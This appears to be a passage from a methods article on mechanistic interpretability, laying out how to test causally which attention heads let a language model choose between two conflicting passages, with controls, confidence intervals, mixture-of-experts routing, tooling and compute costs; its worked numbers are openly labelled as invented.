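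Hu and colleagues' second and third principles distinguish between the claims that Quirke tested. A network may not use information that a probe can decode from it, and a component it does use may not have the role a researcher assigns it. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation in advance and deriving from it what should change, where and when, and what should stay the same. For example, if a head selects subtraction, inserting its output while the network processes another prompt should make the network subtract. Quirke tested this prediction.

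### Errors that remain hard to exclude

Gong and colleagues prove that activation, gradient and the effect of removing a component alone can all be the same for a completely dormant backup as for an irrelevant component. Their search avoids this problem only if the experimenter already knows which component to remove first. If a network has several interchangeable controllers, each may look unimportant when removed alone, and there may be no obvious starting point. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but testing every pair takes 10,296 experiments and every set of three takes 487,344.

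Removing more components also makes a false positive more likely. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can produce internal activations that no input would produce, and larger ablations can take the model further from normal operation. One safeguard is to measure the same ablation's effect on unrelated text. Gong and colleagues found a KL divergence of 0.14 on such text after removing the name movers and the eight heads their method selected, and 0.24 when they removed eight random heads instead. Greater damage to the model as a whole therefore does not explain the selected heads' larger role in the name task.

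Hu and colleagues' first principle is to treat the choice of what to study (a neuron, a head or a larger circuit) as a hypothesis. Tests of single heads could all miss a controller spread over many heads and feed-forward layers, or its signal could reach the answer through tokens that the experimenter didn't intervene on. Their fourth principle is to work out how the components depend on one another, as silencing both hemispheres did in the mouse. The fifth is to repeat the analysis in other conditions and in separately trained networks, because the same computation may use different components in each. These principles help experimenters choose the next experiment, but they don't include a criterion for when enough alternatives have been ruled out.

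A null result is more useful when it comes with a limit on the size of the effect it could have missed. In another of Quirke's tests, Qwen had to solve problems such as (a + b) × c while the experimenter injected a direction for subtraction, and the reverse. The model gave the answer for the injected operation in 0 of 32 attempts each way. The upper 95% confidence limit on that rate is 10.9%, well below the 30% that Quirke had set in advance as the effect to look for. A large effect is therefore unlikely for that direction at that layer, at least when injecting one of the two operations. Injecting the other barely disturbed the model, so that null result is much weaker evidence.

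## A complete test on a large language model

This section describes a proposed test from start to finish. The numbers are invented, and the only real results are those attributed to a named study.

The model reads two passages that disagree, then an instruction to use one of them:

Passage 1: The Halden Prize went to a chemist. Passage 2: The Halden Prize went to a painter. Use passage 1. The Halden Prize went to a

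The prize doesn't exist, so the model can't answer from memory. Each answer should be a single token. The instruction comes after the passages because a model given the instruction first can mark the right answer while processing them, as Llama-70B did with lists.

Let M be the logit of passage 1's answer minus the logit of passage 2's answer. In the intact model, M averages +4 with "Use passage 1" and −4 with "Use passage 2", so the cue effect is 8. When M is 4, passage 1's answer is about 55 times as probable as passage 2's.

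The model may also prefer the word "chemist" regardless of what the passages say. If that preference adds 1 logit to "chemist", M is +5 and −3 when the chemist is in passage 1, and +3 and −5 when the painter is. Swapping the contents of the passages in half the items brings the averages back to +4 and −4. Any preference that remains after the swap is for a position, such as the first passage. Huynh and colleagues guarded against a similar bias in multiple-choice questions by rotating the options. Their stricter score counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer in every position.

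### Choosing the candidates

The hypothesis is that certain heads read the number in the instruction and, at the last token, set the queries of later heads that read the passages. The earlier heads are the candidate controller, and their contribution to the later heads' queries is the candidate path.

The experimenter searches for these heads on 200 items and tests them on 400 others with different topics and wording, because the search may pick heads that matter only for the words in the first set. Khan and colleagues chose layers and heads using questions about departments and topics, then tested them on questions about hardware failures and sentiment. Blocking attention to the option names cut the rate at which the model followed a misplaced name on both sets, from 58.8% to 13.1% on the first set of questions and from 75.0% to 19.4% on the second.

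Attention maps are a poor way to rank heads. Across the 448 heads in that model, the correlation between a head's attention to an option's name and the effect of removing the head was 0.01. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, translated activations from all parts of a model into words and similarly found that the parts where a behaviour was most visible weren't always those where intervening worked best.

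*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. To qualify, a head had to send at least 10% of its attention to a persuasive passage, and patching it had to change the probability of the correct answer by at least one percentage point. But the patches replaced each head's whole output, which also contained information from the options and instructions. The proposed test avoids this problem by patching only the contribution to the later heads' queries.

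### The main runs

1. Run the intact model on every test item with both instructions.
2. Block the candidate path by setting its signal halfway between its values under the two instructions. This removes the difference between the instructions and keeps whatever they share.
3. Make an equally large change to the same number of other active heads in the same layers, as a matched control. Repeat this with ten random sets, since any one set might happen to be idle.
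4. Transplant the signal from a different item with the opposite instruction.
5. Block the path while the model answers from a single passage.

| Run | M, "Use passage 1" | M, "Use passage 2" | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +4 | −4 | 8 |
| Path blocked | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Matched control | +3.8 | −3.8 | 7.6 |
| Opposite signal transplanted | −3 | +3 | −6 |

Blocking the path removes 7 of the 8 logits, or 87.5% of the cue effect. The matched control removes 0.4, or 5%. The transplant moves M from +4 to −3, which is 7/8 of a full reversal to −4. The donor item contained neither "chemist" nor "painter", so the signal can't have carried the answer. As a further control, a transplant from an item with the *same* instruction should leave M near +4.

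The fifth run tests whether the model can still read with the path blocked. With one passage, accuracy is 97% in the intact model and 96% with the path blocked. Filler text of the same length should replace the missing passage, because length alone can affect accuracy. When Huynh and colleagues added five distracting images, accuracy fell by an average of 13.3 percentage points across three models. Five plain black images of the same size still lowered it by 3.2 points.

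Both instructions are needed in every run, because a disturbance might favour one passage regardless of the instruction. The cue effect can't detect this, so the experimenter also calculates the average of the two M values:

bias = ½ · [M("Use passage 1") + M("Use passage 2")]

If a disturbance moved M from +4 to 0 under the first instruction and from −4 to −8 under the second, the cue effect would still be 8 and the bias would be −4. Someone who tested only the first instruction would wrongly conclude that selection had failed.

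*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) reports a real case of this kind in a model that judges photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings. Adding a direction associated with fear raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%, while a random direction of the same size had no significant effect. The model became no better at telling unsafe buildings from the rest (d′ fell by 0.49). The random control showed that the choice of direction mattered, but a separate measure of bias was needed to show that the fear direction made the model call buildings unsafe on less evidence.

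### Varying the strength

On the dose scale λ that Ahmad and colleagues used, the intact run is at +1, the block at 0 and the transplant at −1. The invented results with "Use passage 1" fit a straight line:

M = 0.5 + 3.5·λ

The line predicts +2.25 and −1.25 at doses of 0.5 and −0.5. The slope measures the candidate path's contribution, and the intercept, 0.5, is the contribution from other routes. If M instead stayed at +4 until the dose reached −0.5 and then collapsed, large disturbances might be breaking something that smaller ones don't, or a backup might be compensating up to a limit.

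*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) varied the strength of attention heads in both directions in models whose knowledge conflicted with an image. Strengthening the heads that favoured knowledge and weakening those that favoured the image raised LLaVA-NeXT's factual accuracy to 74%, while doing the reverse lowered it to 16%. As a control, the experimenters applied the same range of strengths to 100 random heads.

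### Removing heads together

The experimenter should also block the candidates in growing groups (the top head, then the top 3, 10, 20 and so on) and compare each group with a random one of the same size. Khan and colleagues did this by replacing heads with their averages, and their results show why the reading check is needed at every step.

| Heads removed | Misplaced name followed | Accuracy on unaltered questions |
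|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Top 10 | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top 40 | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Top 80 | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| Random 80 | 66.8% | 85.2% |

Removing 80 heads had the largest effect of any head removal on the behaviour of interest, but it also left the model unable to answer ordinary questions. Blocking attention to the names in four layers had a larger effect without reducing accuracy, so this more precise intervention gave better evidence.

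If blocking the whole candidate group leaves much of the cue effect intact, the search should start again with the group already blocked, in case self-repair is hiding part of the group's role.

### Number of items and thresholds

The number of items depends on how much the result varies between them. If the reduction in the cue effect has a standard deviation of σ across n independent items, its 95% confidence interval extends about

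1.96 · σ / √n

on either side of the average. With σ = 3 logits and 400 items, this is 0.29. Blocking the path then removes 6.71 to 7.29 logits, or 84–91% of the cue effect, and the matched control removes 1–9%. Halving the width of these intervals would take 1,600 items.

Items that share a template aren't independent, so the formula overstates the information in 400 items from 20 templates. A *bootstrap* can account for this. The experimenter draws 20 templates at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the result, and does this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Huynh and colleagues drew 10,000 bootstrap samples, but of individual questions rather than templates.

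The test should compare accuracy on the same items with and without the block. On 400 items, a drop from 97% to 96% is a drop from 388 correct answers to 384. If the block made 8 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, the 95% confidence interval for the change is about −2.7 to +0.7 points. This can't prove that the block leaves reading intact, but it makes a loss of more than 3 points unlikely.

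The experimenter fixes the thresholds before looking at the test items. These would be reasonable:

- The intact model has a cue effect of at least 4 and follows the instruction on at least 90% of items. Otherwise there is too little selection to study.
- Blocking removes more than half of the cue effect, and the matched control removes less than 10%.
- The transplant changes the sign of M in both directions.
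- Single-passage accuracy falls by less than 5 points.

The whole confidence interval has to clear each threshold. The halfway mark is a convention, and another experimenter could defend a different one if they chose it before seeing the results.

A good prediction also states the direction of the effect. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) tests four heads in GPT-2 that seem to link verbs to their subjects. It predicts that forcing these heads to attend to one noun will affect the model more than doing the same to four random heads. It also predicts that forcing them onto the wrong noun will make the model prefer continuations that fit that noun. The second prediction is less likely to hold by accident, because there is no reason to expect general damage to the model to favour the wrong noun.

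Predictions fail often enough that writing them down is worthwhile. Khan and colleagues could score 12 of theirs, and 9 failed. For example, they predicted that ten heads would account for at least half of the summed effect of all the heads that promoted the name, but those ten accounted for only 29%.

A report of a result should also specify what each percentage is a share of. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose between numbers, transferring one head's output reproduced about 82% of the effect of its whole layer, but only 36% of the original change in the model's preference. Either figure alone would be misleading about the head's importance.

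### What each pattern of results means

The second column gives M with "Use passage 1" after the transplant.

| Cue effect removed by blocking | M after transplant (+4 before) | Controls and reading | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | −3 | Pass | The path carries the choice of passage, and the model depends on it |
| 87.5% | 0 | Pass | The model needs the path in order to choose, but nothing shows that the path carries the choice |
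| 5% | −3 | Pass | The signal can set the choice, but the model has another way of making it |
| 40% | +0.8 | Pass | The path is one of several routes |
| 87.5% | 0 | Control removes 80%, or reading falls to 60% | The disturbance damages the model, so the test says nothing about selection |
| 0% | −3, but the reverse transplant takes −4 to −11 | Pass | The disturbance favours passage 2 whichever signal is inserted |
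| 5% | +3.6 | Pass | The path has no large role on these prompts |

The result in the second row has two likely explanations. The signal may be tied to the item it came from, or other components may still hold the original choice. Transplanting the signal from the same item with the opposite instruction helps distinguish these explanations, because the transplant should then work if the signal is tied to its item.

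The natural next step for the third row is a joint removal. The last row counts as a null result only if the disturbance changed the later heads' queries and moved their attention between the passages.

### Repeating the test on other models

A test on one model supports claims only about that model. Khan and colleagues repeated their attention test on five versions of their model and found that all five read the names in nearly the same layers. The heads were less consistent, and the effects of removing each one correlated at 0.51 between the released version and a version fine-tuned from it. All five versions shared an ancestor, so their agreement is weak evidence about other models.

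The proposed test should therefore cover at least three models from different developers. The items and thresholds stay the same, and the search for heads starts over in each model. The pattern of results has to replicate across models, but the particular heads can differ.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the design carries over to a model with routers. Attention still brings information from the passages to the last token, but the experts can alter the queries. When the experimenter transplants the opposite signal, the routers may also choose different experts, and some of the effect may come from that change.

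Two extra runs separate these paths. The first repeats the transplant but replays the routers' original choices and weights. The second leaves the attention signal unchanged but forces the routing recorded under the opposite instruction. Changes are needed only at the tokens from the number in the instruction onwards.

| What the experimenter changes | M, starting from +4 |
|---|---|
| Attention signal, routers free to respond | −3 |
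| Attention signal, routers held | −2.6 |
| Router scores only | +3.5 |

Holding the routers fixed reduces the movement from 7 logits to 6.6, so they contribute little here. If holding them fixed had left M at +2, most of the effect would have passed through the choice of experts. The control for the third run replays router scores from another item with the same instruction.

The details of a complete test depend on the model. According to Hugging Face's *Hy3-preview* (2026), Tencent's Hy3-preview uses 8 of 192 experts per token plus one shared expert, and its first layer has no router. The developers of vLLM, a program for running large models, explain that Inkling, from Thinking Machines, has two shared experts that take part in the routing scores but can't be among the six that the router picks. Changing a shared expert's score could therefore change the weights of the chosen experts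 without changing which ones run, so a complete record has to include the shared experts' scores.

### Models and tools

Anyone with enough hardware can run these interventions on a model whose weights are public, and many large models qualify. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) covers Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, MiMo 2.5 and GLM-5.1, all released within about a month.

The harder requirement is software that can change a query inside one head. nnsight lets the experimenter read and edit any internal value, including attention patterns, while the model runs. The same code can run on NDIF, a shared research service that keeps large models loaded for its users. TransformerLens gives access to queries, keys, values and attention scores by name. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced support for 48 model designs, but at release the new version couldn't yet split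 a model across several processors or load compressed weights, which in practice limited it to small and medium-sized models.

*vLLM-Lens*, from a UK government code repository, works on models with a trillion parameters. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi-K2.5 in 4 minutes 26 seconds, using four machines with four H100 processors each. With GPT-OSS-120B, this took under 2 minutes on one machine. But the tool currently reads and edits only the residual stream. Researchers could use it to find the layers where the instruction matters and transplant a whole vector there, but they would need extra code to isolate the path to particular heads.

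*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) also splits models over several processors. It reports that in five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, outputs shifted steadily with the strength of an added vector. This suggests that graded disturbances are practical at that size.

### Computing cost

The test takes much less compute than the search. Suppose it has 20 conditions, 400 items, two instructions and prompts of 250 tokens, for a total of 16,000 runs and 4 million tokens. The model only scores the next token and generates no text. A model in which every parameter is active performs roughly two operations per parameter per token, so one with 70 billion parameters needs about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Hardware that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about an hour and a half. Recording the signals first adds to this time, perhaps doubling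 it.

Llama-70B has 5,120 heads. Patching each one separately on 100 items with both instructions takes about a million runs, or 100 hours on the same hardware. A faster search patches whole layers first (16,000 runs) and then only the heads in the most promising layers, but it may miss a group of heads spread thinly over many layers.

In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active experts add to the computation, but all the experts have to fit in memory. Compressing the weights saves memory but changes the model slightly, so the experimenter should use the same version for the search and the test.

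### Fused attention, sparse attention and long contexts

Fast attention code computes the weights in small blocks and never stores the full table, so an experimenter cannot read or overwrite it. TransformerLens avoids this by switching models to a slower "eager" version that stores the table. The table grows with the square of the context length. At 250 tokens, one head has 62,500 weights, and at 100,000 tokens it has 10 billion, which take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each.

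The proposed test mostly avoids this problem because it changes the queries before the attention code runs. To check that attention moved, the experimenter needs only the last token's attention weights, which can be computed from its query and the keys. A knockout needs only a mask. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a version of attention that accepts custom patterns, and Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* explains how to register a new attention function. Setting a weight to a chosen value still requires the slower version or special code.

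A model with sparse attention first narrows the earlier tokens to a subset and then attends only within it. If the subset excludes passage 2, no change to the query can make the head attend to that passage. The step that picks the subset is therefore also a controller, and the experimenter has to record and replay its choices too. vLLM's release notes from July 2026 list special routines for DeepSeek-V4's routing and sparse attention, and code written for ordinary layers may not be able to access the values inside those routines.

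Long contexts also make leakage worse, because thousands of tokens may lie between the passages and the question. A model that writes out its reasoning can state the choice ("passage 1 says...") and then read its own text. Short prompts with an immediate answer avoid both problems, but the result then holds only for such prompts.

### What outsiders can test on closed models

An experimenter with only paid API access to a closed model can still write the items, swap the contents, change the instruction and measure the cue effect. If the API returns token probabilities, M is the logarithm of their ratio. If it returns only text, the experimenter has to estimate M from repeated answers, and the estimate is imprecise when the model is reliable. At M = 4, the model gives the other passage's answer about twice in 100 attempts. If that answer appeared once in 100 attempts, the estimate of M would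 be 4.6, and if it appeared four times, the estimate would be 3.2.

Outsiders can also delete a passage or give contradictory instructions, but these change the input without intervening on the controller. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish network A, whose g selects the signal, from network B, whose g is idle. They could run the full test on an open model that behaves similarly, though two models can behave alike and select differently inside. A stronger option is for the developer to run the test, with outsiders choosing the items and publishing the thresholds beforehand.
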